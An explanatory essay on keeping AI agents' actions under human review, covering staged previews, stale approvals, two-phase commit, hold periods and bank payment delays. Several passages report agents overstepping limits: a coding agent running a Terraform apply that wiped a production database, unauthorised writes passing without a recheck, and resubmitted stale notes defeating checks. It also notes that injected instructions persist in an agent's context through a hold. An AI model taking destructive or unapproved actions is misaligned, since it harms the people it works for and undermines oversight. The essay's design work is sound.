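Predictions also get worse over longer tasks. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models predicted the next state of a computer well but did much worse over whole procedures. Other people's actions add uncertainty. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found this in an experiment with the board game Diplomacy. When a model didn't know the other players' moves, plans looked more successful in its simulation than when the researchers replayed them in the real game.

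Zhang and colleagues tested the limits of judging a request without running it. They prepared 38 pairs of cases in which everything visible beforehand was identical, but one case in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging only what was visible, allowed eight of the 38 requests and withheld 30. Because the paired cases looked the same, allowing a harmless one meant allowing the harmful one too. A more capable model would face the same trade-off whenever the request lacks the necessary information. A check of the actual results classified every case correctly. The researchers designed the pairs to be indistinguishable, so the test doesn't show how common such hidden effects are.

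Checking a command without running it can catch simple errors. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested software that checks whether a command is well formed and whether the program and options it names exist. The software caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. However, it would pass a valid command that deletes the wrong customers.

### What staging and previews leave out

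While a refund waits in the firm's queue, the payment provider hasn't received it and can't reply. The manager can check the amount, but she won't learn that the provider will refuse the refund because the customer's card has expired. Later steps may also need information from the reply. If each email must quote the provider's reference number for the refund, the agent can't finish the emails until the refunds have gone through. Terraform plans have the same gap. KodeKloud notes that a plan often marks a new resource's identifier as known only after the user applies the changes.

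The missing reply can also mislead the agent. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* describes an agent that believes it has sent an email when the message is still waiting for review. It may then write a follow-up that refers to a message the recipient never got. The operator can tell the agent that the email is pending, which complicates its planning, or let it carry on as if the email had gone out. With the second option, if the reviewer rejects the email, later work that relied on it may also be wrong. For the firm, the simplest answer is to work in stages. The manager reviews and releases the refunds, the agent adds the reference numbers to the emails, and the manager then reviews the emails. A gradual rollout would help with the refunds, because releasing two of them first would produce two real replies.

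Previews also omit side effects that the tool doesn't model. Terraform can run scripts on a new server after creating it, but HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* warns that Terraform cannot predict what those scripts do. A reviewer could approve an accurate plan for the server without knowing what the script will delete.

A trial run in a database has a similar limitation, because a rollback reverses only what belongs to the transaction. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes another system for running agents, lists file changes, other programs and calls to remote services among the actions that can't take part in its database transaction. If deleting a customer record causes the firm's software to notify a mailing company, even a trial run might send the notice. To guard against this, EffectMatch first looks for every route by which a change could leave the database,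 and it doesn't start if it finds one that it can neither observe nor block.

Even a complete and accurate preview can't prevent a mistake if nobody reads it. In 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website when the agent ran a Terraform command that wiped the live system behind his course platform (*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, posted as alexeyondata). The system included a database with years of course data, which he later restored. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to tell the real system from the duplicates it was supposed to clean up. Grigorev had let the agent run both the plan and the apply command instead of reviewing the plan himself, and readers criticised that choice when dsr12 (2026) posted his account to a discussion forum.

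An operator can prevent an agent from applying plans on its own by withholding the password needed to do so. The harness keeps the password and accepts only a saved plan that a person has approved. The reviewer may still approve a long plan without reading it, but software can pick out the part that matters most. Terraform ends each plan with the number of resources it will create, change and destroy. If the agent is only supposed to add a web page and the plan would destroy 30 resources, the harness can stop the plan and show the reviewer those 30 resources first.

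## Two-phase commit and approvals that go out of date

A longer review window gives the manager more time to find a mistake, but it also makes it more likely that circumstances will change before the agent acts. Suppose she approves an £80 refund at 10:00 and the agent is due to send it at 11:00. At 10:30, a colleague on the phone to the same customer refunds the £80 by hand. The agent then sends the approved refund, and the customer gets the money twice. Her approval was stale, meaning that the circumstances she gave it for had changed before the agent acted.

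Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, or TOCTOU. It can happen without a reviewer, because an agent often reads something with one tool call and acts on it with the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench from 66 simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. They checked the tasks by hand and found 56 in which a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier call read it. In the chat tasks, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.7 seconds. Fusing the calls into a single tool cut it to 0.07 seconds.

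The 56 tasks are those where an error could occur, whether or not one did. Human review makes the gap far longer. The manager took 265 seconds to notice and judge the queued emails, more than 150 times the gap in the chat tasks. Fusing the calls can't remove her reading time, but it can help if she approves a combined instruction beforehand, such as "refund £80 if nobody has refunded this order yet".

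### How quickly approvals expire

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approvals go out of date in simulations of five automated systems, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to servers. Of the actions that were acceptable when first checked, between 3.4% and 24.7%, depending on the system, were no longer acceptable eight simulation steps later. A step has no fixed duration, so these figures can't be converted into a rate per minute.

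A shorter wait doesn't always help. In a simulated online marketplace, the share of verdicts that changed, including those on actions that became acceptable, rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, it was about 48% after one step and then hardly moved. For a system like that, halving the wait would help little, and a fresh check just before the action would help more.

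Their remedy gives each approval its own lifetime:

lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

If a refund is £20 below the agent's spending limit and the limit has been moving by about £4 a day, the approval would last five days. If the refund were only £4 below the limit, the approval would last one day. With this rule, the share of approvals that expired before use fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of the fall could come from passing fewer actions, although in the sensor network the rule removed every expired approval without lowering the system's average score. The rule also depends on the near future resembling the recent past, so it would not account for the colleague's refund by phone.

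Some approvals are wrong from the start. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for faults that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, the agent OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did, so a shorter wait between approval and action would not have prevented the fault. The coding tool Cursor, for instance, showed the user a command while hiding some of its arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the proportions may not hold for other agents.

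### Two-phase commit, message by message

A system can keep an approval from going out of date by blocking changes to the relevant records until the action is finished. Databases do this when a single change affects several of them. The standard method is two-phase commit, which the database researcher Jim Gray described in *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems* (1978).

Suppose the firm keeps customers in one database and orders in another. Before the agent deletes a duplicate customer, it has to move that customer's orders to the surviving record. If only the deletion succeeds, some orders will belong to nobody. A program called the coordinator therefore manages both changes:

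1. Prepare: the coordinator asks each database whether it can guarantee its part of the change.
2. Vote: each database checks its part, locks the affected records and saves enough information to finish or undo the work after a crash. It then votes yes. If it can't give the guarantee, it votes no and undoes its part.
3. Decide: if every vote is yes, the coordinator records "commit" in its own log. If any vote is no or fails to arrive in time, it records "abort". It then sends the decision to both databases.
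4. Acknowledge: each database completes or discards its part, releases its locks and confirms. The coordinator repeats the decision until both have confirmed.

The commit point for both databases is the moment the coordinator saves its "commit" record. A database can back out by itself until it votes yes, after which it has to wait for the coordinator's decision.

If the coordinator crashes at that stage, the database can't cancel, because the coordinator may already have told the other database to commit. It can't commit either, because the other database may have voted no. It has to keep its records locked until the coordinator recovers or a person steps in, a problem known as blocking. Gray and Leslie Lamport later showed, in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2006), how to spread the coordinator's job over several machines so that the others can finish if one fails.

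The firm could add the manager as one more voter. The coordinator would show her the prepared change and commit only if she and both databases voted yes. The affected records would be locked, so nobody could alter them while she read.

A database that votes yes guarantees that it can still make the change later, but the manager's yes is a judgement about what she has seen and doesn't stop the records from changing. The databases therefore have to vote first and hold their locks while she reads. Colleagues who need the locked records have to wait, as they would if the protocol were blocked, although this isn't blocking in the strict sense because the coordinator is still running and can abort at any time. Adding coordinators won't shorten the wait, since it depends on how fast she reads.

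### What a lock costs while someone reads

If the databases normally hold a lock for 5 milliseconds but must hold it through the manager's 30-minute review, the lock lasts 360,000 times as long (1,800 seconds ÷ 0.005 seconds).

If other people and programs request the locked record ten times an hour, the chance that a request arrives during a 5-millisecond lock is about 1 in 72,000. During a 30-minute lock, an average of five requests arrive, and they wait about 15 minutes on average. If each of those requests also needed a 30-minute review under a lock, only two could be completed an hour while ten arrived, so the queue would grow by eight requests an hour.

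Agents cause similar trouble even when no person is involved, because they take so long to finish a task. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of agents on ten office and server-maintenance workloads designed to make them conflict. In one set-up, each agent locked whatever it read or changed until it had finished, a method called two-phase locking, which is different from two-phase commit. The agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average, meaning that each was waiting for something the other had locked. Running them side by side was only 4% faster than running them one after the other.

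The firm could instead lock the records only after the manager approves, but it would then need another way to deal with stale approvals.

### Checking again at release

A simple option is to lock nothing, check again just before the action, and cancel if anything has changed. This would catch the colleague's refund by phone, but it would also cancel many refunds needlessly. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an £80 refund that an agent proposes while its limit is £100.

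| Change during the wait | Is the refund still justified? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Update the name and pay |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes | Pay |
| The firm corrects its records to show no defect | No | Have the agent reconsider |
| The limit falls to £50 | No | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | No | Block |

Each of these changes gives some record a new version number, so a rule that cancels on any change would cancel all five refunds. The researchers' system, ATR, instead stores the conditions that justify an action and rechecks only those that a change could affect.

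They compared the two rules in 210,000 simulated runs covering refunds, server repairs and purchasing. With no check, the software released all 126,000 actions that had become wrong. Cancelling on any change stopped all of these, but also sent the 84,000 harmless cases back for replanning. ATR handled every case correctly. But the runs repeat only 15 distinct cases, and the researchers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers. In ordinary use, someone has to think of the conditions, and ATR can't check any they miss.

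Even a recheck leaves a short gap before the action. To close it, the service that makes the change has to check and act in one indivisible step, for example by accepting a refund only if the order is still at version 12. This protects only the facts that the service itself checks, so a spending limit stored in another system can still change just before the refund.

LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves a tool call, but Santos-Grueiro found that it doesn't recheck the approval or the underlying records before running the call. In 23 test runs, the owner of a record changed something between the agent's request and its execution. All 28 writes in those runs went through without valid approval, while an added check refused all 28 in matching runs. A better model wouldn't have helped, because the model had no turn between the change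 and the write.

When the model does get a turn, telling it about the change can help a great deal. In another of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs when nobody told it about the change, and in only one run when it received a notice.

The recheck also has to cover the approval. If the manager withdraws her approval at 10:45, the order's version number stays the same, so a check of the order alone would still let the refund through.

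Approvals can also go out of date within a batch. In one test, all five models sent two approved changes to the same support ticket together. The first change gave the ticket a new version number, so the approval for the second was out of date. If the firm tied each of its 40 refund approvals to the version of the whole customer database, the first refund could invalidate the other 39. It would be better to tie each approval to the customer's order and the facts that justify the refund.

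### Binding an approval to exact content

The agent's request can also change during the wait. The design in the UT Austin slides detects this with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the full content of the request. If the agent alters an amount after approval, the fingerprints no longer match and the system refuses the request. The approval also names the person who gave it, expires after 15 minutes and contains a number that works only once.

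*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a related method. When a call needs approval, the software saves the whole call and later runs the saved copy, so the arguments can't change. The agent can work on something else in the meantime. But the customer's account can still change while the call is on hold, so a saved call needs a recheck too.

A crash could also cause the system to use an approval twice. EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues' software for comparing approved changes with actual ones, prevents this by marking the approval as used before sending anything. The approval stays used even if the system crashes a moment later. The manager may then have to approve the refund again, but the system can't issue it twice on the first approval.

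Reviewers sometimes correct a request before approving it. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) store fingerprints of the original request, the edit and the result, and allow only the result to run. They also tie the approval to the version of the organisation's rules in force when the process began. A separate program makes these checks and holds the password needed for the action.

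When an agent proposes the same thing again, an oversight system could reuse the earlier approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on records of 271,035 past human decisions. They reused a decision only when a summary of the new case exactly matched that of an old one, then compared the reused decision with the one the person had actually made.

| Type of review | Reviews avoided | Share of those in which the person had decided differently |
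|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | About 4% |
| Machine translations | 16.8% | About 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | About 38% |

The percentages in the last column follow from the paper's overall disagreement rates. For translations, the summary contained little more than the source text and the two languages, so reviewers may have been responding to something it left out, such as the translation itself. The reliability of a reused approval depends on which facts are used to decide that two cases are the same.

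The 15-minute expiry in the UT Austin slides is an example, not a limit that was measured to work best. An expiry limits how old an approval can get, but it can't detect a change. The colleague might refund the customer two minutes after the manager approves, so the firm would still need to recheck within the 15 minutes.

### Reserving part of a resource

A lock on a whole account stops everyone else from using it, even if the pending action needs only some of the money. Card payments avoid this by separating authorisation from capture. When a guest with £1,000 to spend checks in, a hotel might ask the card issuer to authorise £300. The issuer sets that amount aside without paying it, and the guest can still spend the other £700. At checkout, the hotel captures £240 for the final bill, and the remaining £60 becomes available to the guest again.

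A card authorisation resembles a yes vote in two-phase commit, because the issuer sets money aside before the final decision. But it expires, often after several days, depending on the card network and the type of business. A hotel that forgets about the payment therefore can't tie up the guest's money forever, though it may not be paid if it tries to capture the money too late.

This arrangement doesn't help with the firm's refunds, because the provider pays them as soon as it accepts the request. But if the firm had authorised the original payments and waited a day to capture them, it could have released any duplicates it found that day instead of refunding them. The firm can also reserve money within its own accounts. If the 40 refunds come to £3,000 and the refund budget is £10,000, it can set aside £3,000 during the review and let colleagues use the rest.

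Santos-Grueiro applies the same idea to permission. When separate services keep the approvals and the records, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact change. The record service uses up the permit as it makes the change. The whole process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds in tests.

A permit has to outlast the system's own delays. When 16 workers shared one busy program, the median delay between receiving a permit and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost every permit with a 100-millisecond lifetime expired before it could be used. With a one-second lifetime, about 99% of changes to separate records succeeded. When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, and longer lifetimes made no difference because the first change put the other permits out of date.

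A longer lifetime also has a drawback, because a permit the service has already issued still works until it expires, even if the manager withdraws her approval.

### How agent systems hold back actions

CoAgent, which Lyu, Zhang and colleagues developed as an alternative to locking, splits each tool that changes something into three segments. In a tool that deletes a database, "prepare" saves a copy, "execute" deletes the original and "reverse" restores it. The change takes effect immediately, without the vote or locks that "prepare" involves in two-phase commit. If the change affects something another agent has read, CoAgent notifies that agent, which decides whether it matters and, if so, repairs its own work. CoAgent can also undo changes made in the wrong order, much as a saga runs its compensations.

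Calls that make payments or send emails have no "reverse" segment. CoAgent ranks the agents at the start and refuses such a call until every agent ranked earlier has committed. The calling agent is waiting for other agents rather than a person, but an operator could require a reviewer's approval at the same point.

On the ten workloads, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, but it used 15% more tokens (the units of text that models process) and got about 5% fewer runs right. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. A method that cancelled and restarted an agent after each conflict was slower than running the agents one after the other and used 83% more tokens. In five of CoAgent's 100 runs, an agent wrongly dismissed a notice that mattered.

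*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with stale information in a memory that several agents share. One agent might note that order 841 qualifies for a refund, and another might then pay it. MemTX treats a new note as tentative until it has checked the note's evidence and dates, any conflicting notes, and the notes from which the new one was derived. It blocks an irreversible call while any tentative note exists outside the set that the agent's transaction started with. A stricter setting also requires that set to include at least one note that has passed every check for use in outside actions.

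In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that prevented every wrong irreversible action with all five models tested. On a broader set of 90 tasks, it no longer led when used with the strongest model, GPT-5.5. It completed 75.6%, and the best rival completed 77.8%, a statistical tie. But with the same model, that rival caused harm in a quarter of the refund episodes.

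These results come from the weaker setting. The stricter one has a gap, because a fully checked note about something unrelated to the refund can satisfy it. In a harder set of tests, MemTX correctly rejected an out-of-date note, but the agent then submitted it again. The new attempt started after the newer note had arrived, so MemTX no longer flagged the old one as late. With three of the five models, such resubmissions defeated the staleness checks of all nine methods. The firm could make the same mistake if it let an agent resubmit an expired refund with a new timestamp. A resubmitted refund should need a new approval based on the current records.

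*Agentic Transaction* describes a data-analysis agent that discards both its changes and its record of the attempt when a cycle of work fails validation. On 104 analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same model, but it took 22.8 coding steps per task instead of 9.4. With a stronger model, the gain was smaller, from 74.2% to 77.4%, and the cost per task rose from 12 to 61 cents. The checker is software, and the tasks involve no payments or messages. The results support checking work before building on it, but they don't show what happens when a person takes half an hour to check it.

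### Services with no prepare step

Two-phase commit works only if every party can guarantee a change before making it. Neither an ordinary mail server nor the firm's payment provider can do this, because each only accepts or rejects a request. True two-phase commit across the firm's databases, payment provider and mail server is therefore impossible. In Cordon, Chen and colleagues accept this limit for outside actions. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a running group of servers has a similar limitation, because a new program has to start on the real machines before anyone can see its effects.

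The firm can still coordinate one outside action with its own databases. The databases prepare their changes, and the system then sends the refund. The databases commit if the provider accepts and abort if it refuses. This doesn't work for a refund and an email together, because the firm can't withdraw the refund if the mail server then rejects the message. Sending the email last at least limits the harm from that failure to an unsent message.

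If the provider's reply gets lost, as in the UndoBench tests, the firm can't safely commit or abort. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives this case its own outcome, "indeterminate", alongside "commit" and "deny". EffectMatch saves that status and stops any work that depends on the payment. The firm can save each refund as "pending" before sending it, release the locks, and mark it "paid" only when the provider confirms, so that it doesn't hold locks while someone checks with the provider.

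## Hold periods and what happens when nobody answers

Outside services can't prepare a change and wait to apply it, so the firm has to hold its refunds and emails in its own queue. A hold period helps only if somebody reviews them before it ends.

Hold periods differ in who gets the chance to stop the action. A cooling-off hold gives the person who ordered the action a chance to reconsider, as Gmail's pause before sending does. A veto hold lets an appointed reviewer, such as a firm's office manager, block the action. A challenge hold is open to anyone the action would affect, so the operator has to announce the action in advance, as some blockchain projects do before they change their code.

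The firm could use any of these for its duplicate records. The owner could reconsider the request to delete them, or the manager could check the list. The firm could also email each customer to say that it will merge their two records on Friday unless they object. The customer knows best whether both records belong to the same person. But the email has its own commit point, so someone should review it before it goes out.

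A cooling-off hold fails if the owner still holds the belief that led to the mistaken order. A veto hold fails if the manager is away, and a challenge hold fails if the notice lands in a spam folder.

### Release on silence and cancel on silence

The default on silence is what the system does if the window ends before a reviewer answers. A timed veto releases the action, and a gate with a deadline cancels it. A gate without a deadline needs no default, because the action stays on hold until a reviewer answers.

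Suppose the agent queues the 40 refunds and 40 emails at 16:45 on a Friday with a one-hour hold, and the manager went home at 16:30. With release on silence, the system treats her absence as consent and releases everything at 17:45, though nobody has read any of it. Unless the log records "no answer" separately from "approved", the owner may later believe that she checked the refunds.

If the system cancels actions when nobody answers, none of the 80 actions takes effect, and on Monday the manager has to ask the agent to propose them all again. If she were on leave for two weeks with nobody covering for her, the firm would pay no refunds during that time.

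The better default depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an unanswered action is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful action through, and L the cost of cancelling a sound one. Releasing an unanswered action costs p × H on average, and cancelling it costs (1 − p) × L. Cancelling is therefore better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × L

One default won't suit every action that goes unanswered. In an invented example, if one refund in 50 is wrong, a wrong refund costs the firm £80, and cancelling a sound one costs £2 in staff time and goodwill, then releasing an unanswered refund costs £1.60 on average and cancelling it costs £1.96. Release is slightly cheaper. But if one email in 50 reveals another customer's details, at a cost of £2,000, releasing an unanswered email costs £40 on average, while cancelling it still costs about £2.

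The formula doesn't include how often the manager is absent, because frequent absence makes the choice of default matter more but doesn't change which default is better. However, p is the error rate among unanswered actions, which could be higher than the overall rate because a reviewer may answer the easy requests and put off the confusing ones.

Wrongly cancelling an unanswered request is usually easier to fix than wrongly carrying it out, since the agent can propose a refund again on Monday. But if the agent asks to block a stolen password and nobody answers, cancelling the request leaves the thief with access all weekend.

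| Action | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete duplicate records | Release, once the firm has saved a copy | Staff can restore the records |
| Refund a customer | Release small refunds and cancel large ones | The firm may not get an overpayment back |
| Email a customer | Cancel | Nobody can unsend the message |

The firm also has to link the defaults for refunds and the emails that announce them. If it cancelled refunds when nobody answered but still sent the emails, customers would read about refunds they wouldn't receive.

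The firm can also make it less likely that nobody answers. If the manager hasn't answered after 30 minutes, the system could alert the owner, although it would still need a default in case the owner doesn't answer either. The hold could also count only working hours. If the office is open from 9:00 to 17:00, a one-hour hold that starts at 16:45 on Friday ends at 9:45 on Monday, which gives the manager 45 minutes after she arrives.

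### The UK's delay for suspicious payments

Banks have the most experience of hold periods, mainly because of authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick customers into sending them money. The payment is technically valid because the real customer logged in and approved it. When the UK government announced a power to delay such payments, a minister said it would help banks "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent", according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*.

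UK banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to delay some payments by up to a further 72 hours, as CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* puts it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, explains the conditions in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024):

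- The payment is in sterling and within the UK, and the recipient did not initiate it.
- The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order followed fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- The bank established those grounds by the end of the business day after it received the order.
- The bank uses the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the recipient's bank, to decide whether to pay.

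The limit is the end of the fourth business day after the order, so "72 hours" can be misleading. If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, the usual deadline is Friday and the extended one is the following Wednesday.

The FCA treats an unusual payment as a reason to ask questions, not as necessarily suspicious, because many customers make odd payments for good reasons. A bank that delays a payment has to tell the payer why, and what it needs from them, by the end of the next business day, unless telling them would be unlawful or it has come to suspect the payer too. It also has to release the payment as soon as it is satisfied, so the wait can be shorter than the four-day maximum. The bank has to cover any interest or late fees the customer pays because of the delay, but it doesn't have to compensate them for a missed investment opportunity.

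During the consultation, some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious on the last day and had learned nothing new. The FCA answered that the delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment. So if the customer hasn't answered by the deadline, someone at the bank still has to decide by then whether to pay or refuse.

The government's impact assessment, which the Regulatory Policy Committee reviewed in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), estimated the net benefit at £87.7 million. Banks and other payment firms would gain £86.3 million of this because they would have fewer fraud victims to reimburse. Customers would save the other £1.4 million in the excess of up to £100 that firms can deduct from a reimbursement.

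The government expected 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments to trigger a fraud alert, or 0.04% to 0.24% of all payments. An earlier estimate was 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error. Correcting the error accounts for most of the fall in the estimated annual benefit to business, from £33.1 million to £9.3 million.

The costs are much less certain. The assessment described the costs of new computer systems, contact with customers and delays to legitimate payments, but gave no reliable monetary estimate. The high estimate of the benefit assumes the most alerts, so it would probably also involve the most legitimate customers waiting. The RPC accepted the assessment but called its plan for monitoring the results weak, and said it should have discussed alternatives to adding three days.

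Judging the power's effects requires knowing how many payments banks delayed, for how long, and how many they then refused. The FCA told firms to record all of this but planned to collect it at first through its ordinary supervision. In *Fraud victims get £243 million back*, the Payment Systems Regulator reports that firms had reimbursed £243 million to victims by the end of 2025 and that fraud of the types covered by reimbursement had fallen. The fall doesn't show that delays worked, because the duty to reimburse victims began only three weeks before the power to delay payments and gave banks a financial reason to prevent fraud by any means, including delays.

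### India's proposal to hold every large transfer

In April 2026 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), proposed a hold that would apply even without suspicion of fraud. Its discussion paper, *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), gives the number and value of digital payment frauds reported to a national portal. The averages below are calculated from those figures.

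| Year | Frauds reported | Value (billion rupees) | Average per report (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260,000 | 5.5 | 21,000 |
| 2022 | 690,000 | 22.9 | 33,000 |
| 2023 | 1,310,000 | 74.7 | 57,000 |
| 2024 | 2,400,000 | 228.5 | 95,000 |
| 2025 | 2,800,000 | 229.3 | 82,000 |

By then, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) considered account-takeover fraud negligible. In most cases, victims approved the payments themselves. The RBI therefore proposed that when an individual or small business sends more than ₹10,000 (roughly $100), the bank should set the money aside for a one-hour cooling-off period before sending it. The payer could cancel for any reason during that hour. If the payment looked unusual, the bank could explain its concern and ask the payer to confirm. If the payer did nothing, the payment would go ahead.

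The paper gives two main reasons for the one-hour delay. Fraudsters depend on urgency and constant pressure, which a pause might break, and stolen money is easiest to stop soon after it leaves the account. Neither reason shows that an hour is better than 20 minutes or four hours, and the RBI asked the public whether an hour was reasonable.

The threshold has better support. Payments above ₹10,000, which the hold would have covered, made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. Payments above ₹50,000 accounted for about 92% of the losses, so raising the threshold to that amount would have reduced coverage by only 6.5 percentage points. Choosing between the two thresholds also requires knowing how many legitimate payments fall between them, which the paper doesn't report.

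The proposal exempted payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques. Payers could also skip the wait for a particular payment or a trusted recipient. The RBI acknowledged that a fraudster who can persuade someone to send money may also persuade them to skip the wait.

An hour's delay may also be too short for a victim to escape a scammer's pressure. In a "digital arrest", criminals pose as police and keep the victim on a video call, sometimes for days. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) reports more than 21,900 complaints about such scams between January and August 2026, involving over ₹6.47 billion.

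On 23 November 2026 the RBI published draft rules without the mandatory one-hour delay. According to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), customers could instead nominate an adult to approve transfers above a limit they chose. If that person didn't approve a transfer within an hour, the bank would cancel it. Under the earlier proposal, a different person would have reviewed the transfer, and it would have gone through if nobody responded within the hour.

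In April, the RBI suggested requiring a trusted person for customers aged 70 or over and for people with disabilities. The November version is voluntary for everyone and excludes transfers through UPI, India's widely used instant payment system. Cancelling a transfer when the trusted person doesn't answer is easier to justify if the customer chose both that person and the limit, though an urgent hospital bill could still go unpaid because the trusted person's phone was off. MK reports in *RBI draft* that the public can comment until 14 December and that most of the rules would start on 1 July 2027.

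Four days later, the RBI finalised rules for a different hold, on money arriving in accounts suspected of passing on the proceeds of fraud. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) describes the time limits in the September draft, which the final version may have changed. The customer would have 20 days to explain a suspicious transaction, and the bank would decide within ten days of hearing from them. If the customer didn't answer, the bank would still have to decide within 30 days of starting the hold. If the bank remained suspicious, it would refer the case to the police, but the hold would end after 60 days unless an authority ordered otherwise.

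### Holding everything or only what looks suspicious

A hold on every large payment needs no fraud detector, but it delays every honest payer above the threshold. A hold on suspicion delays few people but misses any fraud that raises no alarm. Which one stops more fraud depends on how good the detector is and how likely victims are to realise the truth by themselves. A hold on suspicion stops more when:

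share of frauds flagged × share of flagged frauds stopped > share of victims who cancel unprompted

Suppose 100 of 100,000 large transfers are fraudulent. If the bank holds every transfer for an hour, 15 victims realise in time and cancel, while 99,900 honest payers wait. If it holds only suspicious transfers, it flags 240, including 50 of the frauds, and stops half of those frauds. That prevents 25 frauds and delays 190 honest payments. If the detector found only 20 of the frauds, the bank would stop ten, fewer than the 15 stopped by holding every transfer. These numbers are invented, and neither country has published the figures needed to fill in the formula.

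A hold on everything can also give a check for suspicious cases time to finish. Under the RBI's April proposal, a bank could have used the hour to look for unusual payments and contact the payer, so a check that took ten minutes would still have finished in time. Without a hold on everything, the check has to finish before the money moves. Likewise, if the firm wants to hold only an agent's suspicious refunds, an automated checker has to examine every refund before the harness sends it.

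A simpler option is to hold actions that follow a particular event. The RBI paper cites Singapore, where banks impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after a customer activates online banking on a new device, resets important login details or first pays a new recipient. The bank can suspend or limit outgoing payments during that time. Nobody has to judge whether the activity is suspicious, and the firm could copy the rule by holding an agent's first payment to any new account.

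### Waiting before installing new software

Programmers have their own challenge hold. Most software relies on packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish online. Coding agents often choose and install packages without asking. Attackers sometimes take over an author's account and publish a new version that steals passwords. Installing it can run the attacker's code immediately, so a review afterwards may come too late.

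A waiting period makes the installer ignore any package version published less than, say, seven days ago. pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, added a setting for this in September 2025. The firm doesn't have to study the package during that week. It relies on security companies and other users to find an attack, and on the site that hosts the package to remove it. If nobody objects, the installation can go ahead by default.

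In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), the security engineer William Woodruff looked at how long each of ten attacks could reach new victims. Eight could do so for less than a week, often only for hours. A seven-day wait would have avoided those eight, and a 14-day wait nine. These are only attacks that somebody found, so the true share that a wait would avoid is probably lower.

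The exception was a backdoor in XZ Utils, a common compression tool, which went unnoticed for about five weeks in early 2024. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it after noticing that logins on a test system were taking half a second longer than usual. His discovery supports the main objection to waiting periods. If everyone waits a week, nobody is using the new version during that week to notice a problem, and everyone may install the attack on the eighth day.

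Woodruff answers that security companies scan new packages soon after publication and don't need a victim to alert them. This works for attacks that a scanner can recognise, which seem to include most of those found within hours, but not for attacks that can be detected only when the package is used. Some people therefore still have to run new versions early, preferably on machines with nothing worth stealing.

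A waiting period also delays repairs. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw and the new version fixes it, waiting a week leaves the firm exposed. The firm needs a way to exempt urgent fixes. The agent shouldn't be able to grant the exemption, because an attacker can also describe a malicious version as an urgent fix.

### Who would notice an agent's mistake

A fraud victim is about to lose money and often knows things the bank doesn't, such as whether they have ever met the person they are paying. Many of an agent's mistakes affect nobody who has both a reason to object and the knowledge to do so. A customer may not object to the deletion of their record because they don't know the agent is about to delete it. A customer who is owed £80 has little reason to complain about receiving £800, even if the firm announces the payment beforehand. An hour's hold on refunds will therefore achieve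 little unless the firm appoints someone to check them.

A package also has thousands of potential users, and one person who finds an attack can protect them all, but nobody outside the firm is checking its 40 refunds.

Cooling-off periods depend on a person's state of mind changing with time, but waiting alone doesn't change a language model's state. If the agent has read a web page containing an attacker's instructions, those instructions will still be in its context when the hold ends. A hold helps only if new information arrives or someone else checks the action in the meantime.

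The agent's owner has one advantage over a fraud victim, because the attacker has deceived the agent and not her. She is more like India's trusted person, who the RBI thought was unlikely to be under the same pressure as the account holder. She loses some of that advantage if she reads only the agent's summary.

The firm can't rely on its bank to hold an agent's mistaken payments either. The UK rules let a bank delay a payment only if it suspects fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, so they don't cover an agent that simply sends a supplier £8,000 instead of £800.

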